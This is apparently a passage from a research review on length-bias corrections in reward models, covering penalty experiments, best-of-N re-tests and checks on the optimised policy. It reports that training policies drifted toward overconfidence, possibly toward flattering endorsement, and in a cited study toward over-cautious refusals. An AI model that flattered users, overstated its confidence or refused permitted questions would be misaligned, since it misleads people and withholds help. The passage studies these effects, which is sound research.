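Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in ordinary training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps using rewards from Skywork-Llama, one of the reward models that penalised expanded mathematics answers in the earlier tests. For every 100 tokens, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward, with four runs at each setting. They then asked each trained model 1,000 TriviaQA trivia questions and how confident it was in each answer. They also asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

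| | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers dropped when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the heavier penalty, answers became shorter, confidence rose and accuracy on trivia fell sharply. Confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness, as the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can cause overconfidence without any length penalty. But here the runs without a penalty stayed close to the starting model on confidence and trivia accuracy, so the penalty must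 have caused the change.

Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. Their explanation is that hedging makes answers longer and reward models score it lower, so a length penalty adds to the pressure on the policy to omit hedges. This corresponds to the negative correlation in the two-feature example. They did not measure whether, among the policy's answers, the score came to depend more on confidence, or whether the policy refused more questions.

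The explanation covers only part of the result. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy. Expressing more confidence does not by itself make a model less accurate on trivia. The loss of accuracy is also measured imprecisely, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for the heavier penalty.

The penalty may have been too large. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, partly because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens, so there was little length bias to remove. The lighter penalty brought answers back to about their original length, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were small and mostly within the noise. The heavier penalty made them much shorter than that. Because confidence also changed, the result counts as substitution in the taxonomy, but a developer would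 reasonably respond by reducing the penalty.

The runs all used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, so they show that the effect can occur but give little evidence of how common it is. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Miao and colleagues, in which policies trained with the same kind of penalty drifted towards over-cautious refusals. Such refusals are nearly the opposite of overconfidence, which suggests that the side effect would be hard to predict from the penalty alone.

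Flattery is another feature that could shift when a developer penalises length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the writer of each post to be at fault. Among responses to the same post, those that endorsed the writer were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). Disagreeing tactfully presumably takes more words. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement.

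This is a correlation in existing responses, and an AI judge decided what counted as endorsement. When the researchers asked for only a verdict, excusing the writer was not reliably associated with the length of the open-ended response. The training experiment also found no significant change in sycophancy, but it measured sycophancy differently, by how often the model gave up a correct answer under pressure.

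### Published corrections under best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length, the regression method of Huang and colleagues and the projection method of Fein and colleagues. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with a 1-billion-parameter language model, then selected the answer that each of five reward models scored highest, with and without each correction. The table shows the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, for 512 general prompts. The win rates, judged by an AI and adjusted for length, compare the answers selected with the correction to those selected without it.

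| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | After regression | After projection | Win rate, regression | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

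The regression method succeeded on the measure it targets, reducing the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled all prompts. But best-of-N selects among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the method left all four newer reward models favoring shorter answers. On mathematics problems, it left all five models favoring longer answers, and AllenAI's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

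Even so, most of the corrections helped. The win rate was significantly above 50% in six of the ten comparisons and significantly below it in three. The projection method improved four of the five reward models on general prompts. On mathematics, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 3.6 points and changed the others' by at most 0.2. The researchers, some of whom had developed the projection method, ran the regression method at an untuned default strength.

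AllenAI's result with projection is the most awkward. Its correlation with length within prompts, which is the better measure, fell almost to zero, yet its win rate was the lowest in the table. The researchers did not measure confidence or flattery in the selected answers, so we cannot tell whether this was substitution or overcorrection, or whether the improvements elsewhere were free of substitution.

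Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, including the two methods they re-tested, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve measured an improvement in the optimised policy but did not report the other features needed to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in a policy's true quality. Many of the methods may work well, but the evidence needed to show this is missing.

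*Patterning in Practice* reweights each training comparison using estimates of how it affects the reward model's errors on a benchmark. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on pairs in which the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, and fell by 14.0 points on pairs in which the correct answer did. When the styles matched, it fell by 1.5 points. The reward model evidently relied less on style and judged content about as well as before. Because the benchmark had a category for safety prompts that the model should answer, it also revealed a side effect, a collapse on those prompts, which the researchers traced to a small class of training pairs. These results cover only a reward model's choices between existing answers, so they don't show how a policy trained on it would behave.

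### Checks on the optimised policy

Lamparth and colleagues mainly recommend running the corrected reward model in best-of-N selection or a short training run, and comparing the resulting policy with one from the uncorrected model. They ask developers to report at least true quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. The judge of quality should not work from the same specification as the reward model, because it would then tend to approve of the same mistakes.

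If quality falls, the developer should try weaker versions of the correction by subtracting only a fraction of the term $g_i\phi_i$. An improvement at half strength would mean the full correction subtracted too much. If no fraction helps, the feature probably carried useful information, or was correlated with something that did, and the developer should reconsider removing it.

Other checks test the choices that the theorems identify. Developers should test at least two starting policies from different model families, calculate the correction on at least two audit sets (one labelled by people and one by AI, for example), and measure correlations within prompts. They should also report the spread of scores before and after the correction, so that readers can see any change of scale. These checks take more work than running a benchmark, and a benchmark designer cannot do them alone, because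 whoever proposes a correction has to say which features count as spurious.

The measurements are easiest where answers can be checked. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on questions with an answer key that the reward model never saw, and compared reward with correctness on all 25,600 answers from each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. Answers grew longer, but the reward did not rise with length. Without an answer key, a developer would have to pay experts to judge a sample of answers at intervals.

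Retraining the reward model as the policy changes addresses the shift more directly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new labels, by giving more weight to existing comparisons whose answers the current policy is likely to write. Retraining at intervals improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method requires the probability of each training answer under the starting policy, which developers who use public comparisons may not have. It also keeps any bias in the original raters' choices.
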